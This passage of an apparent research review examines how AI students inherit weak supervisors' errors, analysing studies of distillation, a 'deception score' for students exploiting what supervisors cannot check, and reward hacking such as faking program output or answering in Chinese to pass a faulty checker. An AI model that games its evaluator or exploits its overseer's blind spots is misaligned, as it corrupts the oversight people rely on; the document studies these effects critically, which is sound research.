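In experiments by Oh and colleagues with a nonlinear student, the effect of full training depended on the number of pseudolabels. The supervisor was right on 85.1% of test inputs. With 75 pseudolabels, the student fitted them all and did about as well as the supervisor. With 2,000, it also fitted the labels but beat the supervisor, an example of benign overfitting. With 20,000, overtraining erased the student's early advantage. Oh and colleagues suggest that once the student answers the correctly labelled examples confidently, these have little further influence, so the mislabelled examples dominate training and undo what it learned.

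They found a weaker version of this pattern with altered handwritten digits. The student was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the supervisor with 500 pseudolabels, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000 and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. Results varied by one to four points across five runs, so the drop from 2.4 to 0.7 points is only suggestive.

Benign overfitting requires enough spare features to memorise each error separately, so it doesn't refute an argument about unlimited labels. The mimicry argument seems right for students that can represent the supervisor, see enough labels and train to completion. It doesn't determine how close a given training run is to that limit.

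### Different forecasts for larger students

The active-bottleneck theory gives opposite forecasts for larger students depending on the supply of labels. Suppose the inputs have 400 dimensions, of which 20 matter, and the supervisor has 16 random features. Its large-scale formulas then give the following approximate results:

| Pseudolabels | Student features | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Any number above 240 | Beats the supervisor |
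| Unlimited | Between 24 and 400 | Beats the supervisor |
| Unlimited | More than 400 | Copies the supervisor exactly |

A student with 100 labels has too few to copy the supervisor, so extra features do no harm. With unlimited labels, only a shortage of features can prevent copying, and a student that grows past 400 features loses its entire advantage. Adding labels can also help or hurt. A student with 320 features beats the supervisor when it has between about 45 and 143 labels, does worse than the supervisor from there up to about 650, and beats it again with any larger number.

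The pretraining results suggest instead that larger or better-pretrained students improve as their features come to represent the task, then level off because of the supervisor's bias. In Oliveira and Paquette's account, width beyond what the task requires matters little, and the outcome depends on when training stops.

These forecasts also differ about which errors remain. If scale mainly gives students finer resolution, larger students should start to keep small clusters of errors that smaller students corrected, such as a single mislabelled breed. If better organised features matter more, larger students should correct clusters that smaller students kept. An experiment could test this by training students of several sizes on the same pseudolabels for comparable effective training times. It should track each cluster of supervisor errors separately, because in total accuracy gains on some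 clusters could hide losses on others.

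## Where trained language models keep their supervisors' errors

Most weak-to-strong experiments with language models report only overall accuracy or error, as Xue and colleagues did when they tested their metric. A few also examine which answers the student shares with its supervisor. In 2023, for example, Burns and colleagues measured agreement, the share of test inputs on which the two models give the same answer.

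### Agreement on right and wrong labels

If a student agrees with its supervisor more often than the supervisor is right, the student must share some of the supervisor's errors. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of inputs and its student agrees with it on 80%. They can share a correct answer on at most 70% of inputs, so they share a wrong one on at least 10%, which is a third of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. This happened on language tasks, chess puzzles and preference prediction, and at every model size.

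The researchers then separated the inputs the supervisor got right from those it got wrong. Larger students agreed with the supervisor less, especially where it was wrong. This surprised the researchers, because larger students have more capacity to imitate and they hadn't stopped training early. They published these results as curves, with few exact numbers.

The curves may overstate how much imitation falls with size. The language tasks have two possible answers, so a student that rejects a wrong label is right. Larger students are more accurate and would probably get more of the mislabeled inputs right even if wrong labels influenced them just as much. Comparing each student with its strong ceiling on the same inputs would separate higher accuracy from reduced imitation. The curves also combine all of the supervisor's mistakes, so they could hide small clusters of errors that only the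 larger students keep.

Students picked up more errors as training went on. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the true labels often rose and then fell, well before it had seen every training example once. Compared with training to the end, stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points on the language tasks and about 5 points on preference prediction, but finding that moment requires true labels.

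Burns and colleagues reduced this imitation with an auxiliary confidence loss, an extra training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the pseudolabels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student's agreement with the supervisor fell mainly where the supervisor was wrong. In a few cases, the student matched the true labels more often than the labels it had trained on. When the student was small, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training.

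In another experiment, directly relevant to the theory of expansion, they had the student model rephrase each input and penalised it for answering the two versions differently. This didn't help on the language datasets they tried, whereas a similar penalty raised accuracy by 19 percentage points in one of Wei and colleagues' image experiments. Perhaps the pretrained student was already consistent, or perhaps the supervisor would have mislabelled the rephrased inputs too, in which case there would be no correct labels for the penalty to spread. Running the supervisor on the rephrased inputs would have distinguished between these explanations.

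### Artificial label errors

In one experiment, Burns and colleagues also controlled the kind of errors in the labels. The student was a linear classifier on a language model's internal features for science questions, and the supervisor was a linear classifier that used only some of those features. The student could therefore imitate the supervisor exactly. It improved very little on the supervisor and agreed with it far more often than the supervisor was right. When the researchers instead trained the student on correct labels and randomly flipped the same share that the supervisor had got wrong, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

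In a third version, the researchers combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor with 300 features. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, so it removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones. The projection argument predicts this, since the student's features can express the supervisor's function but not most of the random flips.

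They then fine-tuned students on several language datasets, keeping the number of wrong labels fixed but changing which inputs had them. The wrong labels were on random inputs, the longest inputs, the shortest inputs, or the inputs that the strong ceiling answered most or least confidently. Students learned errors on the longest inputs much faster than they learned a real supervisor's errors. When the errors were random, students' accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

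This is close to the comparison of scattered and clustered errors that the studies of noisy fine-tuning lacked. Every label on the longest inputs is wrong. But the student may not treat long inputs as similar to each other, and Burns and colleagues didn't measure the density of wrong labels in its representation.

In the most extreme test, every prompt included an added sentence that gave the supervisor's answer and asked what the student thought. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. The added sentence gives the student a single feature that predicts every pseudolabel perfectly. A student with an accurate internal model of its supervisor would have much the same information without the sentence.

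### Error overlap before and after training

For open models, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, provide more exact figures. They build on a measure called error consistency, which corrects for the agreement that two models would have by chance. If the models' accuracies are a and b and their errors are unrelated, both are right or both are wrong on a share c = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of inputs. If the observed share is o, then

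error consistency = (o − c) / (1 − c)

In the earlier example, the supervisor was right on 60% of inputs and the student on 72%, so c is 0.544. If the supervisor also makes every error the student makes, o is 0.88 and error consistency is about 0.74. If their errors are unrelated, error consistency is 0. Goel and colleagues extend the measure to use the models' probabilities and to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

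They applied it to 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks, with supervisors of one to three billion parameters and students of seven to nine billion. They measured similarity before the student trained on any pseudolabels, then compared it with the student's gain in accuracy. The correlation was −0.85, so students gained more on tasks where their mistakes had overlapped less with the supervisor's. Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy between the two models, and it weakened to −0.35 after controlling for them.

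Li and Cai cite this result as evidence that a supervisor's value depends on more than its accuracy. In their simulation, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when its errors had no structure and 0.34 when they did. They do not settle whether this also holds for real models.

The next measurement by Goel and colleagues comes closer to counting inherited errors. They split the test inputs by whether the supervisor and the strong ceiling were each right. When only the ceiling was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time on average. Since the tasks have two possible answers, it repeated the supervisor's mistake the other 28.1% of the time. When only the supervisor was right, the student was right 42.2% of the time.

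When the supervisor and the ceiling disagreed, the student therefore matched the supervisor more often if the supervisor was right. We would expect this if correct labels spread to similar inputs more easily than wrong ones. But many of the ceiling's mistakes may be close to the decision threshold, where any change in training could reverse them.

The averages also suggest that the student inherited roughly a sixth of its errors from the supervisor. The supervisor was right on 79.2% of inputs, the student on 82.5% and the ceiling on 86.3%, and at least one of the supervisor and the ceiling was right on 89.2%. The supervisor was therefore wrong and the ceiling right on about 10% of inputs. The student repeated the supervisor's mistake on about 2.8% of all inputs, out of the 17.5% it got wrong. The supervisor and the ceiling were both wrong on another 10.8%, so a student could share many more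 errors with its supervisor without having learned them from wrong labels. These students trained with the confidence-weighted objective of Burns and colleagues, and ordinary fine-tuning might pass on more errors.

Shared errors of this second sort may become more common. Goel and colleagues studied 130 language models and found that the mistakes of more capable models overlapped more, even when the models came from different developers. They didn't measure how densely wrong labels surrounded any input, but they found that students returned to their earlier answers more often on new inputs than on training inputs. This suggests that the supervisor's influence is partly limited to the examples it labelled.

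### Learning from a teacher's scores

A student can also learn from its own outputs. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and a teacher scores each token. *ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied which teacher errors this procedure passes on. Its teachers are larger than its students, so the experiments don't test weak supervision, but they track a single known error more precisely than any of the studies above.

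The task was to score eight items, such as products in a shopping search, and return a list with one entry for each. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the teachers on lists, a random 20% of which stopped after the seventh item. The teachers then ended about a fifth of their own lists early. At the start, the students made this error in at most one of 808 samples.

The researchers compared two training objectives, reverse KL and forward KL, named after the two orders of the KL divergence. Under reverse KL, the student samples a token, and the teacher's score reflects how much more likely that token is under the teacher's distribution than under the student's. Under forward KL, the student learns to predict a token that the teacher would choose at the same point in the student's text. After 42 training steps, forward KL had raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points across four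 model families, while reverse KL had raised it by less than 0.05 points.

The explanation concerns the size of the update. Let p be the student's probability of ending the list early at the critical point, q the teacher's probability, and η the learning rate. In a simplified model, the log-odds of the error, ln(p/(1 − p)), change at the following rates:

reverse KL: 2ηp(1 − p) · [ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p))]

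forward KL: 2η(q − p)

The factor p makes the reverse-KL update very small when the student rarely makes the error. The table lists both rates, divided by η, for a teacher that makes the error 20% of the time.

| Student's error rate, p | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 0.008 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 0.064 | 0.38 |
| 3% | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Li and colleagues tested this explanation by enlarging the reverse-KL update to the size of the forward-KL one, but only at the point where the student decides whether to end the list after seven items. The error then appeared in about 20% of samples from the Qwen3 student and 24% from the Llama student. Just tripling the update at that point produced the error in 7% of Qwen3's samples. A version of reverse KL that scores every token, whether or not the student samples it, still passed on almost none of the error in 42 steps,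 so the student's failure to sample the error isn't the whole explanation.

### A threshold of about one sample in a thousand

Reverse KL does pass on errors that the student already makes, even if it makes them only very occasionally. Li and colleagues gave students different starting error rates by including a few shortened lists in the students' earlier fine-tuning. Each row below is an average over three training runs.

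| Student | Error rate before distillation | Rise after 42 steps, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.051% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.11% | 11.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.087% | 0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.33% | 14.7 |

The smaller model's two starting points were 10 and 25 shortened lists. The simplified formula suggests why the threshold is so sharp. The updates that promote the error grow as it becomes more common, so a rare error spreads slowly for a long time and then very quickly. Halving the starting rate roughly doubles the time before the fast phase, so a run of fixed length may end before that phase begins.

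On this account, the threshold depends on how long training lasts. When Li and colleagues continued training for 210 steps from a Qwen3 student that almost never made the error, three of eight runs reached about the teacher's error rate and the other five stayed near zero. Under the simplified formula, such late transfer can't happen from that starting point, and the researchers use the formula only for the direction of the effect and the rate at which an error finally settles.

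An error can also spread to a student that has never made it, if the error is linked to something the student does often. In another experiment, the student often continued its list past the eighth item and never stopped early. The faulty teacher ended lists where the student ran on, and training with it removed the overruns but raised early stopping from zero to 9% of samples. Training with a teacher without the fault removed the overruns just as completely, but early stopping remained below 0.1%. The two decisions share parameters, so learning to end the list after eight items probably also made the student more likely to end it after seven. Training with the faultless teacher would then have discouraged this new error, while training with the faulty one let it persist.

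Rarity may matter much less in longer training. In a run on mathematical problems with about 57 times the update budget, the student adopted phrases typical of its teacher regardless of how rare they had been. These included 1,248 phrases that hadn't appeared in any of 1,024 samples from the student before training. For the median phrase among these, the student closed 97% of the gap to the teacher's frequency.

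### Why theories of fixed labels don't cover this directly

The theories of neighbourhoods, expansion and representation geometry assume a fixed distribution of inputs, each with a pseudolabel. In on-policy distillation, the inputs are the student's own partly written answers, so the student's behaviour determines which inputs occur. A teacher's error on an input that the student never produces has no direct effect. Under reverse KL, an error's influence also depends on how likely the student already is to make it, which the majority rule does not account for.

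This can reverse the rule's prediction. Li and colleagues trained one teacher to end 78% of its lists early, making the error more common than the correct choice. After 42 steps, reverse-KL students still hadn't made the error in any of the 800 samples from each run. Both objectives are minimized when the student matches the teacher, so they differ in how quickly students get there. This resembles early stopping in random-feature networks, except that those networks learn a pattern slowly because it is complicated, while these students learn the error slowly because they start with little tendency to produce it.

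The forward-KL results fit the majority rule better. The table compares Qwen3 students' randomly sampled answers with their greedy outputs, which always use the most probable token.

| Teacher's error rate | Student's error rate in random samples | Valid greedy outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 13% | 99.7% |
| 48% | 25% | 94–96% |
| 78% | 63% | 16–21% |

After 42 steps, the student's most probable output was almost always correct if the teacher erred less than half the time, and usually wrong if the teacher erred in a large majority of cases. But at step 28, students of both the 48% and the 78% teacher made the error in 76% of samples, and almost none of their greedy outputs were valid. The agreement with the rule is also weak evidence, since any student that reproduces its teacher's probabilities would have the same most probable answer as the teacher. The experiment sets how often the teacher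 errs at one decision, but it doesn't measure the density of wrong labels among similar inputs or cluster them on particular inputs.

In the first row, the student makes the error in more than a tenth of its samples, but anyone who checks only greedy outputs would miss it. Ordinary fine-tuning on lists written by the faulty teacher, which is closer to weak-to-strong training, also passed on the error in every run. After the same 42 steps, the error appeared in about 10% of samples.

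### Repeated misreadings of images

Ending lists early is an artificial error. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Visual Claims Step by Step for On-Policy Distillation*, studied mistakes that a teacher makes naturally when it reasons about images, such as misreading a number in a chart. The teacher had eight billion parameters and the student two billion, so here too a stronger model supervised a weaker one. The student trained on geometry problems with a form of forward KL.

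The researchers used one language model to find claims in the teacher's reasoning that contradicted the image and to write corrections, and a second to verify them. They then tested two students on separate questions, mostly about charts, where the teacher had made a verified error. One student had trained only by ordinary distillation, while the other had also learned to prefer corrected steps to the teacher's wrong ones on the geometry problems.

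| Student's response | Ordinary distillation | With corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the teacher's wrong claim | 7.2% | 3.6% |
| Wrong in another way | 41.9% | 43.7% |
| Correct | 50.9% | 52.7% |

Training with corrections halved the number of repeated errors, but only half of that reduction became correct answers. The rest became other mistakes.

Li, Cao and colleagues detected repeated errors by matching words, so they caution that their rates don't directly measure whether the student inherited the teacher's meaning. Word matching would miss a student that repeats the teacher's misreading of a number in different words, and it might count one that uses the teacher's words in another sense.

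The comparison also lacks the student's rate before distillation. The two models belong to the same family and may misread the same charts for reasons unrelated to training. Across general image benchmarks, the share of the student's descriptive steps that contradicted the image was 40.6% before distillation and 42.0% after. On mathematical benchmarks, it fell from 48.1% to 45.7%. Distillation therefore had no consistent effect on the overall rate of misreadings, and these figures don't show how many of the repeated misreadings it caused. The study didn't measure how often the teacher gave wrong descriptions of similar images.

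### The missing measurement

None of these experiments measured the density of wrong labels around the inputs that language-model students got wrong, so the majority rule has only indirect support in language models. The clearest support comes from Burns and colleagues' experiments with artificial errors, where the same number of wrong labels did very different amounts of harm depending on their location.

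An experimenter could test the majority rule directly with little more than an ordinary weak-to-strong experiment. Before training, they would use the pretrained student's features to find the training inputs nearest each test input, and count how many have wrong pseudolabels. After training, they would look only at test inputs that the supervisor gets wrong and the ceiling gets right. Students in Goel and colleagues' experiments were right on 71.9% of such inputs. If the majority rule holds, this figure averages a rate near 100% where wrong labels are a minority among the nearest training inputs and a rate near zero where they are the majority. If students do about equally well in both groups, either the rule is wrong for language models or the pretrained features are the wrong measure of similarity.

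## Whether these accounts suffice without a model of the supervisor

Even without that measurement, we can see that wrong labels alone could make a student's errors cluster on its supervisor's failures. For example, a labeller who takes film reviews literally would mark sarcastic ones as positive.

1. The labeller fails on sarcastic reviews, so the wrong labels in the training set are mostly on sarcastic reviews.
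2. These reviews share features in the student's representation, because a pretrained language model can recognise sarcasm.
3. Training teaches the student to give sarcastic reviews the label that most of them carry, "positive".
4. New sarcastic reviews have the same features, so the student gets them wrong.
5. The labeller would get them wrong too, so the student's errors cluster on the labeller's failures.

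Like the network that learned to call poodles cats, the student has learned something false about its inputs and nothing about the labeller.

The argument proves only that this can happen. Steps 2 and 3 are assumptions about the student, and real students may not satisfy them. Another student might infer that a literal-minded reader wrote the same labels, then label each review as that reader would. Both students fit the labels equally well and make the same mistakes on new sarcastic reviews, so we couldn't tell them apart with more data of this kind.

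The earlier calculation about mimicry suggests when a model of the supervisor would be easier to learn than separate exceptions. Suppose an exception such as "sarcastic reviews are positive" takes 20 bits to state, and a description of a literal-minded reader takes 300. Separate exceptions are then the shorter explanation if there are fewer than 15. The student should therefore be more likely to model a supervisor with many weaknesses that share one cause than a supervisor with a single gap. If the student already learned in pretraining how literal-minded readers think, the description takes fewer bits and becomes the shorter explanation at a smaller number of exceptions.

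### Observations that would separate the explanations

The table lists four observations on which the explanations disagree, leaving aside errors that the strong ceiling also makes.

| Observation | If the student only fitted labels | If it answers as its supervisor would |
|---|---|---|
| Errors where wrong labels are scattered in the student's features | Rare, because correct labels outvote them | Common wherever it can predict the mistake |
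| Errors far from any wrong label | No particular reason to expect them | Common wherever the supervisor would fail |
| Wrong answers the supervisor would not have given | Common around clusters of wrong labels | Rare |
| Artificial clusters with the size and density of real ones | Kept as often as real ones | Kept less often |

Errors that look scattered to a person may share a feature nobody noticed, such as a double negative. In Li and Cai's analysis, the student's own features determine which errors it inherits, so the experimenter has to measure scatter in those features. One way is to train a simple classifier on the pretrained student's activations to predict which labels are wrong. If the classifier beats chance on held-out inputs, the errors aren't scattered. If it doesn't, the errors may still share a feature too complicated for it to detect.

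This test also has a conceptual problem, because a model of the supervisor would itself be one of the student's features, and the supervisor's mistakes would be clustered in it. No student could reliably reproduce, on new inputs, errors that are scattered in every feature it has. A useful test would check whether the errors are scattered in the features that describe an input's content and clustered only in a feature that tracks what the supervisor would answer.

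Errors on examples unlike any that were mislabelled are better evidence of whether the student models its supervisor. Suppose no training review uses faint praise, and a test review of a film praises only the popcorn. A student that models a literal-minded labeller would call the review positive, while one that has only learned to misjudge sarcasm should get it right. But sarcasm and faint praise may share a feature, such as favourable words with an unfavourable meaning, so wrong labels on sarcasm could cause errors on faint praise through ordinary generalization. Wrong labels might also make the student slightly worse at everything, so these errors would count as evidence of a supervisor model only if they matched the labeller's weaknesses.

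When labels spread to neighbouring inputs, the student can also give wrong answers that the supervisor would not have given. The student on the ring mislabelled inputs on either side of the arc in this way when m = 3. Such errors are evidence against the student copying the answers it predicts its supervisor would give, although a student with an inaccurate model of its supervisor would make some too. They are compatible with a student exploiting its supervisor's ignorance, as in Yang and colleagues' methamphetamine example, because that student only has to predict that the supervisor can't check the answer and can then give any wrong answer.

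### Matching real and artificial clusters

The most direct test compares a real cluster of supervisor errors with an artificial one. Suppose the literal-minded labeller marks 120 of 150 sarcastic reviews as positive. The experimenter picks 150 other negative reviews, all of war films, that the labeller gets right. The experimenter then trains a second student on labels that are wrong for 120 of the war-film reviews and right for the sarcastic ones.

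If the two students repeat their clusters of errors equally often on new reviews, size and density are enough to explain the real cluster. If the sarcasm errors are repeated much more often, something else about them matters. Perhaps they make sense as the mistakes of a particular kind of reader, while the mistakes about war films don't.

A fair comparison requires the two groups to be equally compact in the student's pretrained features, equally hard for the strong ceiling and equally close to correctly labelled reviews. Real supervisor errors tend to fall on difficult inputs, where a student is less likely to resist a wrong label, so careless matching would favour the explanation that the student models its supervisor. Burns and colleagues' students learned errors on the longest inputs much faster than a real supervisor's errors, the opposite of what this explanation predicts, but the two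 sets of errors weren't matched for compactness.

Li and Cai's analysis also suggests a way to check whether two clusters of errors match. If a linear classifier on frozen features can express equally large parts of both clusters, then under squared loss they harm it equally on average, regardless of who made the errors. The experimenter can therefore run the comparison on such a classifier first. If the clusters differ in their effect on it, they don't match. Any further difference when the whole model is trained needs another explanation.

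The experiment would need many pairs of clusters. With 150 new test reviews per cluster, error rates of 85% and 75% differ by only about two standard errors, and similar reviews don't provide independent evidence. Equal error rates also wouldn't rule out a supervisor model, since a student could model the artificial labeller as someone who misjudges war films. Checking for errors on reviews far from both clusters would help, because a literal-minded reader has other predictable weaknesses, such as misreading faint praise, and the artificial labeller has none.

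### Conflicting objectives and the deception score

Yang and colleagues argue that students do track what their supervisors know. In their experiments, a supervisor such as GPT-2 learns from 4,000 correct labels to pick the more harmless of two responses to a prompt. It then labels another 4,000 pairs of responses to train a larger student. The students include models from the GPT-2 and OPT families, Mistral-7B and, in additional runs, Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

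To see which answers the student would give up, they add an objective that conflicts with harmlessness. In the explicit version, whenever the student prefers the harmful response, an extra loss term strengthens that preference. In the implicit version, the student also trains on 4,000 correctly labelled examples of helpfulness. A conflict error is a test pair that the student gets right after training for harmlessness alone and wrong after training with the added objective.

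Yang and colleagues count a model as knowing the answer to a pair if, after training on correct labels, it gives the harmless response a probability of at least 0.75. The deception score is the share of conflict errors that fall where the strong model knows the answer and the weak one doesn't:

deception score = (conflict errors where ceiling ≥ 0.75 > supervisor) / (all conflict errors)

When students learned from the supervisor's probabilities, the scores were all around or above 0.2, and some exceeded 0.5, especially with the smallest GPT-2 as supervisor. The scores rose as the capability gap widened. The pattern was similar when students learned only from which response the supervisor preferred. Each result comes from a single run.

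Yang and colleagues hypothesize that students detect the limits of their supervisor's knowledge, either from its probabilities or from its mixture of right and wrong choices. They tested this by removing every training pair on which the supervisor gave the correct response a probability below 0.75, so that the student saw only correct, confident labels, along with an equal number of helpfulness examples. The deception scores did not fall consistently. They suggest that the student might still infer its supervisor's strengths from how the remaining examples are distributed across subjects.

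### Weak signals and missing labels

These results have simpler explanations. A supervisor that labels a pair wrongly gives the correct response a probability below 0.5, so the region that it "doesn't know" contains all of its wrong labels. The other labels in that region are correct but low-confidence, while all the labels outside it are correct and confident. A student that fits these labels will therefore favor the correct answer less strongly inside the region, and an added objective will tend to change its answers there first.

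Yang and colleagues' example, a prompt asking for ways to steal electricity, fits this description. The supervisor gave the harmless response a probability of 0.43, and the ceiling gave it 0.99. The student gave it 0.53 after training for harmlessness alone and 0.30 after training with the helpfulness examples. This is a moderate drop, about 0.97 in log-odds, but it changed the student's answer because the student was nearly undecided after training for harmlessness alone. The same drop would lower a probability of 0.90 only to 0.77, so the answer would still be right.

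The explicit conflict favours errors in this region even more directly. Suppose the supervisor gives the harmless response a probability m, and the student currently gives it a probability p below 0.5. The extra loss has a weight of 0.5, so the gradient of the total loss with respect to the student's log-odds is

(p − m) + 0.5p

This is zero at p = m/1.5. If m is 0.60, the student settles at 0.40 and stays wrong. If m is 0.90, the balance point would be 0.60, so the student rises past 0.5, where the extra loss switches off, and continues towards 0.90. The student can stay wrong only if m is below 0.75, the same cutoff below which the supervisor counts as not knowing the answer.

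This calculation treats each training pair separately, whereas a real student's answers to similar pairs change together. It also applies only when the student learns from probabilities. When the student is trained only on the supervisor's choices, the extra term is too weak to keep the student's answer wrong if the label is right. Conflict errors can then persist only where the label is wrong, and those pairs are again inside the region. In both cases the objective produces the pattern even if the student doesn't know its supervisor's limits.

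The implicit conflict has no such switch, and Yang and colleagues used it for the test with filtered labels. Filtering removes the wrong labels, along with every other label in the region that the supervisor doesn't know. The student's answers there depend on coverage expansion, which Theorem 4.2 limits only if the unlabelled inputs have enough labelled neighbours and the student treats neighbours alike. Meanwhile, the helpfulness examples push against harmlessness, with no labels in the region to counteract them. We therefore expect conflict errors to remain there after filtering, even if the student has inferred nothing about its supervisor.

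Yang and colleagues also tried giving less weight to pairs on which the supervisor was unsure, but this had little effect. A pair with a probability of 0.60 received a weight of 0.2, compared with 0.9 for a probability of 0.95, which further weakened the signal in the region. Adding an intermediate model, which learned from the supervisor and then taught the student, did lower the scores. They suggest that a student finds it harder to deceive a teacher that knows more. But a more capable teacher probably also provides more correct and confident labels in the region, which would protect the student's answers there in any case.

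### A score that rises with the size of the region

As a model becomes more capable, it is confident and right on more of the inputs where its supervisor isn't. If the inputs that only the model gets confidently right accounted for 30% of the eligible test pairs, and conflict errors fell at random, the deception score would be 0.30.

Suppose instead that conflict errors are always k times as common inside the region as outside it. If the region makes up a share r of the eligible pairs, then

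deception score = kr / (kr + 1 − r)

With k = 3, the score rises from 0.25 to 0.43 to 0.67 as the region grows from 10% to 20% to 40%, even though the student's behaviour inside the region, relative to its behaviour outside, hasn't changed.

Yang and colleagues consider this possibility but don't control for it. With the largest GPT-2 model as supervisor, they find that the score grows faster than the region, especially under the explicit conflict, and conclude that stronger students are probably more prone to deceive. But in the example, the score rises by 18 percentage points while the region grows by 10, even though k is unchanged. Faster growth relative to the starting values would be better evidence, because a constant k above 1 can't produce it. That comparison would still be imperfect, because they measure the region as a share of all test pairs, and only pairs that the student gets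 right without the conflict can become conflict errors. A stronger student may get more of the region right, so the number of these pairs can grow faster than the region.

A better measure would compare the rates of conflict errors inside and outside the region, using only pairs on which the student was equally confident before the conflict. This would remove the effects of both region size and borderline answers. The experimenter could also run the matched control by picking a region unrelated to the supervisor's competence, softening or removing its labels to match those in the real region, and adding the same conflict. If conflict errors concentrate equally in both regions, the result can be explained without assuming that the student models its supervisor's limits.

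### Answers that an evaluator judges

So far the student has had no influence on its labels. A student trained on an evaluator's judgments of its answers has some influence, because it produces the answers being judged. If it happens to produce a wrong answer that the evaluator accepts, training makes that answer more likely.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls an evaluator's errors random if they depend only on whether the answer is right. Such errors weaken the training signal without changing its direction. If the evaluator accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of right ones, the average signal is multiplied by 1 − a − b, which is 0.6 when both fractions are 20%. Systematic errors depend on some other property of the answer, such as a keyword, which a student can learn to produce.

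In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on decimal arithmetic with a deliberately faulty checker. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving at a mediocre level. When it accepted any answer containing "python", accuracy collapsed to nearly zero. The model had learned to write what looked like a program and its output, with an arbitrary number as the result.

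The density of errors doesn't explain these outcomes. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the correct answer on either side, and training levelled off. Accepting them on only one side halved the range of accepted errors but led to worse results. A keyword's effect depended on how often the model already used it and whether answers containing it tended to be right. Rare habits that accompanied wrong answers disappeared, much as rare errors failed to spread under reverse KL in *ErrOPD*.

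A student can find an evaluator's weaknesses without representing the evaluator. When Egashira and colleagues rejected all answers in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive English words that got past the language detector. Trial and error is enough to explain both results, since any answer that happened to get past the detector earned a reward. Real checkers have such weaknesses too. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines wrong programs that a deployed set of software tests accepts. The tests' errors recur on the same tasks, as a weak supervisor's do.

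*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* allows a comparison between students that imitated the responses the supervisor preferred and students trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to the supervisor's preferences. The table gives the share of each student's errors made when the student was confident and the supervisor was unsure.

| Dataset | Supervisor's training | Student imitates preferred responses | Student uses reinforcement learning |
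|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fine-tuning | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reinforcement learning | 0.6% | 45.7% |
| HH-RLHF | Fine-tuning | 2.3% | 16.2% |
| HH-RLHF | Reinforcement learning | 4.0% | 7.3% |

Reinforcement learning gives the higher figure in all four rows, as we would expect if it steers students towards answers that the supervisor can't judge. But it also spreads out the students' confidence scores. In the second row, their standard deviation is about 0.12 with imitation and 0.30 with reinforcement learning. An error counts as confident only if the student gives the correct response a score below 0.25. If the scores centre on 0.5, that threshold is more than two standard deviations below the centre with imitation, but less than one with reinforcement learning. Some of the difference may therefore reflect greater confidence overall. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong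 Alignment* treats its results as exploratory because they cover only eight settings.

### The blind-spot conservation conjecture

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studies a system in which a cheap model answers questions and a verifier checks each answer. The verifier passes accepted answers to the user and sends rejected ones to a teacher model, and the cheap model then trains on the teacher's replacements. Wrong answers that the verifier accepts never enter training, so nothing corrects them directly.

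Their conjecture of "blind-spot conservation" concerns the answers that are both wrong and accepted. If the student starts with an error rate q₀ and the verifier accepts a share β₀ of its errors, these answers make up q₀β₀ of the total. The conjecture is that this quantity stays constant while training removes the errors that the verifier can detect. If correcting detectable errors also fixes some undetectable ones, the remaining error is

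q₀β₀ − γq₀(1 − β₀)

where γ is the number of undetectable errors fixed for each detectable one. The derivation assumes that the verifier's blind spot and the mix of questions don't change.

In a simulation with a simple classifier as the student, q₀ was 0.438 and β₀ was 0.764, so q₀β₀ was about 0.334. The final error among the answers that reached users was 0.249, from which Rajput and colleagues calculate γ ≈ 0.83. That figure assumes training removed every detectable error, but detectable errors fell only from about 10.3% to 5.5% of answers. Undetectable errors fell from 33.4% to 24.9%, so they were neither exactly conserved nor eliminated. Because detectable errors shrank by a larger proportion, the undetectable share of the student's errors rose from 76% to 82%. This student had no representation of its verifier. Its errors became more concentrated in the blind spot only because the verifier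 selected the student's training data.

That effect is modest. A student that trained on all of its wrong answers, with a perfect verifier to find them, still had an error rate of 0.283, compared with 0.304 for the student with the faulty verifier. This student would have made most of the remaining errors anyway.

Rajput and colleagues couldn't test the conjecture on real language models, because training on the replacements made their students worse. They found that the verifier's estimate of the error rate stayed at about 3% while the true rate varied between 14% and 32%. The verifier was also often more capable than the student, so it was not a weak supervisor in the usual sense.

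They also took a measurement before any training, which is more relevant to Yang and colleagues' results. The share of wrong answers that GPT-4o mini accepted as the verifier on school mathematics problems rose from 12% for a student with half a billion parameters to 55% for one with 14 billion. These students had never trained on the verifier's judgements, so they can't have learned its weaknesses that way. More capable models apparently make mistakes that are harder to spot. Some of the rise in deception scores with capability might have a similar cause, and comparing the students before training would show how much.

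### Changing what a model believes about its grader

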